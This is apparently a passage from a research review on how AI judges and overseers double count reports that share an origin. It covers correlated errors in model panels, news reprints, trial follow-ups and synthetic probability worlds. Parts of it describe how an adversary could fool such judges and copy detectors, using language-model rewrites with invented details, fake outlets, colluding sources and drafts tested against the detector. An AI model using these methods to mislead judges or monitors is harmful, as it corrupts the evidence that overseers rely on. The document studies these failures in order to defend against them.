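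The proof deals with reports that are only a yes or no, but real reports are texts that often show signs of their origin, such as names and figures that survive rewriting. Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of a common origin. The proof fully applies to texts only if a copier can produce anything that an independent source might have written. An ordinary reprint rarely meets this condition, but an adversary can come close by having a language model invent different details for each fake source.

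A track record can also reveal copying. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, so the chance that they agree on twenty in a row is about 1 in 50,000. An overseer that saw this could reasonably infer that the sources are connected. But new identities have no track record, and an adversary who controls older ones can have them disagree on questions that don't matter to him.

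### Many readings of one document

It would also be a mistake to count all reports with a common origin as one, because people who read the same document may notice different things in it. Bara models this for a numerical quantity, such as a company's revenue. The document gives the quantity with a random error of variance σ². Each of m readers then makes a further error of variance ν², independently of the others. The document is the evidence root, meaning the original from which the reports descend. The combined precision of the reports, which is one divided by the variance of the error in their average, is

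J = 1 / (σ² + ν²/m)

More readers reduce ν²/m but leave σ² unchanged, so precision cannot exceed 1/σ². Dietrich and List's jurors, who all respond to the same evidence, face a similar limit.

For example, suppose the document's error has a typical size of 3 and each reader's error a typical size of 4. A single report then has a typical error of 5, the square root of 9 + 16. The table shows the typical error of the average of several reports.

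| Reports | All from one document | Each from a separate document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 0 |

Three readers who each read a different document would have a typical error of 2.9, lower than any number of readers could achieve if they all read the same one.

We can also express this result as a number of independent reports. If ρ is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the document, then m reports count as m / [1 + ρ(m−1)] independent ones. In the example, ρ is 9/25, or 0.36. Sixteen reports from one document therefore count as 2.5 independent reports, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.8.

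This calculation assumes the readers make unrelated mistakes, but copies of one AI model may misread a sentence in the same way. If the correlation between their reading errors is γ, the ceiling on precision falls to 1/(σ² + γν²).

### An experiment with 20,000 model calls

Bara tested these predictions in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. In the main task, the model read a short memo about a fictional company and estimated the company's total quarterly revenue. The memo gave one segment's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. True revenue averaged about 500. The memos contained a deliberate error with a typical size of 50, so even a model that read them perfectly would not get the true figure.

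A formula then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the proportion of intervals that do. Bara compared a formula that treated all reports as independent with one that took into account their provenance, a record of which memo each report came from.

When all the reports came from one memo, coverage under the formula that assumed independence fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32. With 32 reports, the formula's typical error was about 5.5 times its stated uncertainty. Coverage under the formula that used provenance stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

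Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo behind all 16 reports, coverage was 0.400 for the formula that assumed independence and 0.860 for the one that used provenance. With 16 memos, coverage was 0.927 for both. The overconfidence therefore came from treating reports with a common origin as independent, not from the large number of reports.

The provenance formula still fell short of 95% coverage largely because the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Bara estimated the correlation between its reading errors at 0.719. Averaging 32 readings reduced the error variance by only 18%, whereas independent misreadings would have allowed about 65%. With the measured values, the formula counts 32 readings of one memo as about 1.2 independent reports. Allowing for this correlation brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided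 to test this correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of memos, so the improvement doesn't come just from fitting the same data.

Another experiment tested software that groups similar reports and counts each group once. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four, and their explanations were worded either alike or differently. Different wording increased the average number of groups by 1.425, while using four memos instead of one increased it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the threshold chosen on separate data, the software wrongly merged 62% of pairs of reports from different memos when the wording was alike, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when the wording differed.

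The small effect of origin is limited evidence because Bara replaced the model's own explanations with text from fixed templates, which did not draw on the individual memo or the model's answer. The text that the software compared therefore contained almost no trace of its origin. The experiment shows that wording alone can mislead this kind of software, but not how often real rewrites would escape detection.

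All these results come from one small model and one type of synthetic memo. The overconfidence also came from a formula designed to assume that the reports were independent. Bara did not ask a language model to read the 32 reports and say how confident it was, so the experiment does not show whether an AI judge would double count them. The experiment also did not include an adversary. An adversary who can write 32 reports about one memo can also write 16 false memos, and accurate provenance records would then show 16 separate roots.

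### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.719 is between repeated readings by one model. Using different models as checkers helps less than an operator might expect, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they included only questions that both had answered wrongly, because two good models agree on most questions by both being right.

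Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

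Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, rather than because the models have similar training. Either way, a second model's agreement gives an overseer weaker evidence than it would if the models' errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This method counted shared mistakes as correct, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key.

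In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested panels of AI judges that chose the better of two answers. Both papers used the discount given above, m / [1 + ρ(m−1)], setting ρ to the average correlation between the judges' errors.

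| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small downloadable models, each with two different prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small downloadable ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions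 the best single model beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. However, Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Hossain and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate judges all appear to be wrong when the key is wrong. If three judges each made independent mistakes on 5% of questions and the key was wrong on 3%, their measured error correlation would be about 0.33. But the correlation was also 0.60 on a set of questions about safety, where the same models were right only 71% of the time. About a quarter of the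 answers in the key would have to be wrong for otherwise independent judges to produce that figure.

The number of equivalent independent judges describes how much information a panel's votes contain, not how accurate the panel is. Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors less alike and still make its decisions worse. On the main set of questions, the mixed panel of eleven models was worth 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models were worth 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

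A panel whose judges show low correlation on ordinary questions may still fail against an adversary, who can look for inputs that mislead several judges at once. Hossain and colleagues found that when failures are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the panel's average correlation can fall even as its majority decisions become less reliable. An operator who monitors only the average could therefore think the judges are becoming more independent and miss that the panel is easier to fool.

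## Reprinted news stories shown to AI judges

An AI system that looks for a second source in the news will often find a reprint of the first, because newspapers share stories for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how common reprints are, tested whether AI judges count them as separate evidence, and tried removing them before the judge read the reports.

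### How much news is copied

The researchers drew 200,000 English-language articles at random from a public archive covering 2017 to 2019. Software listed every five-word sequence in the first 2,000 characters of each article. The similarity of two articles is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. For example, if two articles have 320 sequences each and share 240, they have 400 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 0.6.

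Checking every pair of articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the software used MinHash to condense each article into a short list of numbers and estimated similarity from those lists. It linked articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6 and joined linked articles into chains.

This detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so was missing the matching articles for many copies. Of the 12,243 chains, 7,550 involved just two outlets, and 165 involved eleven or more.

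Metales and colleagues classified 150 linked pairs of articles by why they matched. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, and in 40 they belonged to the same media group. Another 22 pairs came from other licensed content, such as columns. Eight came from press releases, and one came from a site that republished another outlet's article. The remaining 27 matched only because of standard text such as login pages. Ignoring text that recurred across many articles raised the detector's precision from 82% to 97% and hardly changed the overall share of copies.

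An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed in every case on whether the articles were connected. A system that looked only for agency credits would miss more than half of the genuine copies, because those were not agency stories.

The detector still linked 92% of 200 articles to the originals after the researchers cut the agency credit, the opening line and the last 30% of each one. But when three language models each reworded the same 200 articles, it linked none of the 600 rewrites.

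### Three reprints instead of one report

For the main experiment, the researchers invented people, facts about them, and newspapers to report those facts. Each report was a single sentence under a newspaper's name, such as one giving Lima as Ta Tasken's birthplace. They prompted the judge to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False.

The four judges were Llama 3.2 and phi4, two small models that the researchers ran themselves, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers queried the Gemini models around 1 November 2026. Google's *model versions* page dates both to June 2025, and by then Google had already released a newer frontier model, introduced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran with its smallest reasoning budget, which left it little room to think about where the reports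 came from.

The table shows the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three in different wordings, from three outlets | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

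Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1% of these claims. With reports, the judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no other knowledge of those people. Accepting a false claim therefore does not by itself show that a judge made an avoidable mistake. The informative results are how acceptance changed when the researchers changed the evidence.

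Two extra reprints had a large effect on the small models. Llama 3.2 switched to True on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither switched the other way on any claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim when shown one report, so its results reveal little about how it handles agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to True on 22 claims and away from it on 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

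These figures are shares of claims, not levels of confidence, so a small increase in confidence can change many answers at once if a judge is slightly too doubtful to accept most claims. When the judges could also express doubt by answering Unsure, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after seeing one report, 59% after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Reprints therefore did influence it, which the experiment with only two answers had not shown clearly.

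Some increase is defensible, because nothing in these prompts identified the reports as copies. Three reporters who each checked a birth record could all write the same short sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for varied wording is also reasonable up to a point, since independent reporters usually phrase things differently. But an adversary can easily vary the wording, and Bara's proof shows that it is not possible in general to tell from the text of reports whether they are independent.

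The small models accepted claims less often when shown ten identical reports than when shown three. This resembles the pattern that Bayes' rule produces when one adversary may control every source, but the judges probably did not reason that way. Telling them that all ten reports came from one wire story did not reduce acceptance further. Some of phi4's answers to long prompts also ran past the length limit, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Excluding them raises phi4's acceptance rate on ten reports from 0.50 to 0.61.

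The judges were harder to sway on real facts. With no report, they accepted about 6% or 7% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts. Three identical reports raised this to 24% for phi4, 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of genuine updates to known facts rose by similar amounts, so the reports made these judges more likely to accept both kinds of claim but no better at telling them apart.

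### Notes about where the reports came from

In further prompts, the researchers varied the outlets and what they told the judge about the reports' origin. These are the results for the same 80 claims.

| Three reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, all from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Identical, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
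| Identical, with a false note that they are independent | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Identical, with a table giving the same original source for each | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Different wordings, with a note that they rewrite one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Identical, credited to Reuters, AP and BBC News | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The clearest test of double counting is the case where judges were told in a note that the reports were one source. Three reprints should then persuade a judge about as much as one report does. But phi4 accepted 82% of the claims, compared with 21% on a single report, and Llama 3.2 accepted 74%, compared with 6%.

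Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It accepted 64% of the claims when shown one report, but none when shown three reports with the note. A judge that counted the three reports as one source would have accepted about 64% again. Gemini also rejected every true claim about invented people when the note was present. The note therefore worked as a warning against the claim, not as information about how many sources supported it. Someone could stop this judge from accepting a true story by attaching such a note to it.

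The false note about independence did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance, so an adversary would have gained nothing by claiming that his copies were independent. But the experiment did not include differently worded reports with a note about independence, so it does not show whether the judges would give well-documented independent evidence the extra weight it deserves.

Llama 3.2 accepted three reprints only when they appeared under different newspapers' names. Repetition under one name raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 62%, and different names raised it further. Invented outlets are therefore useful to an adversary even if they all publish the same sentence.

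Crediting the reports to famous news organisations did not make the judges more likely to accept the false claims. When the reports were identical, it lowered phi4's acceptance from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%, perhaps because identical text from three rival organisations looks suspicious. By contrast, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that phi4 and other models strongly prefer some real outlets over others. Those models had to choose between equivalent stories from different outlets, and an outlet's name can decide such a choice without making an uncontested claim more believable.

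A model may recognise that sources share an origin and still not discount the repetition, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) shows for medical papers that report on the same trial. The news experiment also had no exact figure for how confident each judge should have been, unlike the tests in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026).

### Repetition against a more credible source

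The judges in the news experiment never saw a report that contradicted the others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested conflicting sources by giving 13 freely downloadable models two tables about a fictional person or thing that disagreed on one detail, then asking which value was right. They measured preference for a source as the change in an answer's probability when the tables named their sources.

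Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then tested whether a false majority could outweigh the government's table:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two social media users each supplied the same table. This shifted the models' preference by an average of 33.9 percentage points, and all 13 now favoured the users.
- **Two users, one table.** A single table named both users as its sources. The shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government.
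- **One user, two tables.** The same user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30.0 points, and all the models again favoured the user.

Two users who agree provide the same evidence whether their names appear above one table or two, so the difference between 6.2 and 33.9 points comes from the layout. Printing one user's table twice adds no evidence, yet it had nearly as much effect as adding a second user. In this experiment, the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many sources supported it.

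Llama 3.2 was one of the 13 models Schuster and colleagues tested, yet three reprints under one newspaper's name did not persuade it in the news experiment. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The 13 models had to choose between two values, so a slight preference could decide the answer, whereas a judge asked whether a claim is true can say no. Repeated reports also don't always add their full effect. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that reports given one after another changed models' answers by less than the sum of their separate effects.

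Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but most still did not return to their original preferences. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider credibility. When a government table competed with a repeated table that named no source, this combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and preserved 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government. None of the sources in the test had investigated anything independently, so the test does not show whether the trained model would still recognise real corroboration.

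### One report from each chain

Metales and colleagues instead left the judge unchanged and used software to show it only the earliest report from each detected chain. They tested this on a simulated model that keeps learning from the news. The simulation came from *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), which found that such a model learns nearly every lie its judge approves and few others.

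Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 lies, with reports arriving over 30 simulated days. Half of the true claims came from a single chain and half from two or three independent chains. Lies came as an original report with ten verbatim copies, as an original with ten reworded copies, or from two colluding sources. The simulation randomly determined whether the detector caught each copy, using the measured rates of 92% for edited copies and zero for reworded ones.

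The table shows the share of claims that two counting rules and the four judges each accepted. Where a judge has two figures, the first is for all the reports and the second is for one report per chain. A single figure applies to both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested only on the verbatim copies.

| Rule or judge | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
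| Accept after three reports | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Accept after two chains | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.56 → 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| phi4 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.47 | – | – |

Counting reports without a judge was the worst policy. It accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because each copied lie had eleven reports and most true claims had one or two. It rejected the colluding lies only because the researchers gave each of them two sources, and an adversary who knew the rule would add a third.

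Showing one report per chain reduced the share of copied lies that each of the four judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since removing copies cannot help a judge that already accepts claims based on a single report. The defence is also limited by the judge's quality. Among the claims that Llama 3.2 accepted, the defence cut the proportion of lies from 41% to 33%, but accepting every claim would have given 25%.

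A detector that catches 92% of copies still has to catch all ten. If it misses copies independently, the chance that it catches every one is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one copy looks like a new source, which is why the rule that required two chains accepted 57% of copied lies. With twenty copies, the chance of missing at least one would be 81%. To keep that chance to 5% with ten copies, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of them.

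The procedure also gave repeated lies more chances to be accepted. The judge reconsidered a claim whenever the evidence it saw changed, and one approval was enough for acceptance. A judge that became suspicious at ten identical reports might already have accepted the claim at three. Removing copies reduces both the number of reports in each prompt and the number of times the judge reconsiders the claim.

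### Names and figures that survive rewriting

To catch reworded copies, Metales and colleagues looked for details instead of phrases. A rewritten article usually keeps the names, numbers and quotations of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones. If E(o) is the set of such details in an earlier report and E(r) the set in a later one, the novelty of the later report is

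N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

Novelty is the share of the later report's details that the earlier report lacks. If a report has ten details and eight of them are in the earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 81% of Llama 3.2's and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. When the researchers told phi4 to add a few invented names, figures or quotes, the test still caught 74%. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had both judged independent. TF-IDF, a standard similarity measure that gives rare words more weight, distinguished rewrites from these independent articles about as well as the test did.

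The test was much worse at detecting copying by journalists. It caught only 11 (17%) of 63 pairs of articles that came from the same source through ordinary newsroom practice. Journalists who rework an agency story or press release usually add names and figures, which makes the article look new. These additions may be real reporting, but they don't support the original claim unless they bear on whether it is true. For example, a local politician's comment on a national unemployment figure is not evidence that the figure is right.

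Comparing details can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one report has a minister confirming a story and another has the minister denying it. Both may contain the same names, so the test could treat the denial as a copy. Because the judge sees only the earliest report in a chain, it might never see the denial.

The researchers then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles to which they had added the claims. The table shows the shares of lies that the small models accepted.

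| How the lies spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Two colluding sources | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find the reprints. This problem does not affect the rewrites, on which the defence did much better than in a simulation that assumed independent misses. In that simulation, phi4 still accepted 41% of reworded lies.

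The detector's misses were concentrated in a few articles. The researchers had phi4 write ten plain rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the detector missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, at least one rewrite would have escaped for 46% of the articles, but this happened for only 15%. This concentration helps against an adversary who simply sends more rewrites. However, an adversary who could test drafts on the detector might look for an article whose rewrites tend to escape.

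With the defence, phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 about 10 points fewer. Repetition had led Llama 3.2 to accept true claims as well as lies, so it stopped accepting some true claims once the copies were removed. The judges read only the sentence containing the claim, not the whole article. A judge with the full text would have more evidence of a common origin, but also more material that could mislead it.

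### Sources that collude without copying

The defence had almost no effect on collusion, even with real articles. Each colluding lie was added to two independent reports of the same event. Neither report derived from the other, so the defence had nothing to remove, and the judge saw the same two reports with or without it. The tiny change for phi4 arose because the detectors occasionally merged independent articles by mistake.

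Collusion also required fewer reports than copying. With all reports shown, phi4 accepted 62% of lies from two colluding sources and 57% of lies from an original and its reprints, which appeared at eleven or more outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted only 30% of lies from two colluding sources. The researchers did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro on collusion, but it had accepted every false claim that three outlets each worded differently.

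Merging articles more readily would catch some colluders, but the judge would also accept fewer true claims. In the simulation, when the rate at which the detector wrongly merged independent chains rose from 5% to 30%, phi4's acceptance of colluding lies fell from 58% to 48%, and its acceptance of true claims fell from 49% to 42%.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text to who owns the outlets, when the articles were published and which agencies they credit. These details can link articles that share no wording, if the colluders left such traces. Another option is to rely on sources that the adversary cannot reach. Metales and Grabenheinrich had tried this by letting the learner accept a claim that contradicted its existing knowledge if a trusted source agreed. With honest sources, 23 of every 1,000 claims it learned were lies. When an attacker planted matching sources for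 30% of the lies about known facts, the number rose to 65, compared with 41 for a judge working alone.

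## AI models told that reports share a source

A trial registry, a publisher's records or a system log sometimes shows an overseer that two reports have a common origin. The overseer must still use this information correctly to avoid double counting, and most of the news judges failed to do so after reading a note that three reports came from one source. Other experiments have given models fuller information about origins, and in one of them every question has an exact right answer.

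### Two papers from one clinical trial

A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by longer-term or subgroup analyses. A later paper can add detail, but it describes the same patients, so it cannot confirm the result as a second trial could.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* tested whether five AI models respect this distinction. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It then saw either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. Two similar cases used trials of asthma and kidney disease drugs.

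Each model did two tasks in separate calls, so neither answer could influence the other. In the recognition task, it saw both candidate papers and chose the one that added independent evidence. In the aggregation task, it saw the original evidence plus one added paper and judged how well the combined evidence supported the claim. It could also mark the evidence as independent corroboration. Over-crediting meant using this mark when the added paper came from the same trial as the original evidence.

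OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the separate trial in all ten recognition calls for each of the three cases, but gave too much weight to the paper from the same trial in all five aggregation calls for each case. In all 45 calls with an exactly repeated passage, it treated the repeat as a duplicate or as leaving the evidence unchanged. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same gap between recognition and aggregation in some cases.

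The 15 aggregation calls repeated each of three inputs five times, so they show that GPT-5.5's answers were stable, but not how often it would make this mistake across medicine. The results for the small models are even less complete, because the researchers rejected 70 to 155 of each model's 550 responses for breaking the format rules.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap. The recognition prompt included the rule that a follow-up report on the same study is not independent, but the aggregation prompt did not define independence. GPT-5.5 may have identified the papers as sharing a trial but treated any separate publication as "independent". In the kidney disease case, it stopped over-crediting when the researchers added the rule to the aggregation prompt, and also when they told it directly that the papers came from one trial. Qwen3-4B over-credited the paper in all five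 calls either way, so a missing definition cannot explain its errors.

In two later cases, about HIV and lung cancer treatment, the researchers also told the models to group papers by trial before combining them. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's over-crediting fell from four of five calls to none in each case, and it still credited the separate trial every time. Ministral-3-8B's fell from five of five to none on lung cancer, but it gave no usable answers on HIV. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B over-credited every time with or without the instruction. The prompt with the instruction also included labels showing which papers belonged together, so the test does not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the labels.

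Without the grouping instruction, GPT-5.5's mark did not reliably show which papers came from a new trial. In a further test with two versions of the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the mark in 16 of 20 calls that added a paper from the same trial. It both gave the mark and used the new evidence in only 14 of 20 calls that added a separate trial. The mark does not measure confidence, so these results do not show how much the additional paper strengthened GPT-5.5's belief in the claim.

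### Artificial worlds with an exact answer

Shao and colleagues measured this strength directly by inventing worlds in which the correct confidence can be calculated. Each world has a hidden state, either 1 or 0, and the model must give the probability that it is 1. Two sources each take one reading of the state and issue three reports of that reading. A reading may be wrong, and each report may misstate the reading.

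A single report is right 65% of the time in every world. The worlds differ in where the errors arise, and therefore in how strongly reports from one source depend on one another. The researchers measure this dependence as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right.

| Dependence | Source's reading is right | Report misstates the reading | Value of three agreeing reports from one source, in independent reports |
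|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35.0% | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 0% | 1.000 |

At a dependence of 0, the readings are always right and each report makes its own errors, so three reports from one source are as good as three from different sources. At 1, all the errors are in the reading and the reports are copies of one another. Between 0 and 1, each further agreeing report adds less than the one before. At 0.3, the second counts as 0.527 of an independent report and the third as 0.176.

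The prompt gives the model the starting probability, how the reports arise, the error rates and the source of each report. The model only has to combine the reports correctly, without working out who copied whom.

Take a world where the starting probability is 0.5 and the dependence is 0.3. The three reports from source F all give the state as 1, while those from source B give 1, 0 and 1. The probability of F's three reports is

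if the state is 1: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

if the state is 0: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

In each line, one term covers a reading of 1 that all three reports pass on correctly, and the other covers a reading of 0 that all three misstate. Source F multiplies the odds of state 1 by 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. A single report would multiply them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The table gives 1.702 because 1.86 raised to that power is 2.87.

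Two of source B's reports contradict each other and cancel out, which leaves one report's worth of evidence and a multiplier of 1.86. The odds are therefore about 5.3 to 1, and the exact answer is 0.842. A model that treated all six reports as independent would answer 0.922, and one that used only the earliest report from each source would answer 0.775.

### How heavily four models weighed agreement

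Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such worlds to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to a source whose three reports agreed.

| Dependence | Exact value | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
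| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

Opus was within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two worlds, and Sol in all but one. They also handled labelled copies correctly. Their answers were almost the same whether the researchers replaced a report with a verbatim copy of an earlier one or with a paraphrase of it. A new report changed their answers by the right amount.

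Haiku gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level, and its error was largest for copies, which it treated almost as independent. With its weight for copies, two agreeing sources would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.97, when the correct answer is 0.78. Luna gave agreeing sources too little weight. More than half of its answers repeated the starting probability, and its weight for copies would raise 0.5 only to about 0.54.

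These differences may partly reflect how much the models worked through the problem before answering. The researchers set reasoning to low for Opus and Sol and turned it off for Haiku and Luna, though Haiku could still write out steps before its answer. When they later asked Haiku for only the number, its average response shrank from 189 tokens (short pieces of text) to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 on the same 998 worlds.

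Two older, freely downloadable models also over-counted copies. Qwen2.5 32B gave three copies the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. Printing the reports under a heading for each source makes shared origins easier for a person to see. This layout reduced Qwen's average error on copies by about a third but nearly doubled Gemma's.

### Counting each source once

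A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and to assume it had a 0.65 probability of being right. They left all six reports in the prompt.

The table shows the average squared difference between each model's probability and the exact one, first without the instruction and then with it.

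| Dependence | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.079 → 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.047 → 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.043 → 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.031 → 0.001 | 0.029 → 0.026 |

The instruction harmed Opus and Sol most when the reports were independent. In those worlds, the three reports from a source share a label but no errors, so a model that uses only one of them discards two thirds of the evidence. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every world. Their answers had been right without it, so following it gave them the rule's full squared error of 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.21 in probability. If they had made yes-or-no decisions from their answers, they would have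 been wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

When the reports were copies, the instruction almost eliminated Haiku's error, because counting one report per source is then correct. Haiku mostly followed the instruction at every level of dependence, so its results were close to what the rule alone would produce. The instruction improved Haiku's results when dependence was 0.6 or higher and worsened them when dependence was 0.3 or lower.

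Luna's results show why an operator should not judge such an instruction by whether the model follows it. When the reports were independent, Luna's answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 worlds. In 164 of those, the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna tended to give anyway. Yet Luna was the only one of the four models that the instruction helped at this level. It repeated the starting probability less often and its answers moved closer to the exact ones, though they were still less accurate than the other models'.

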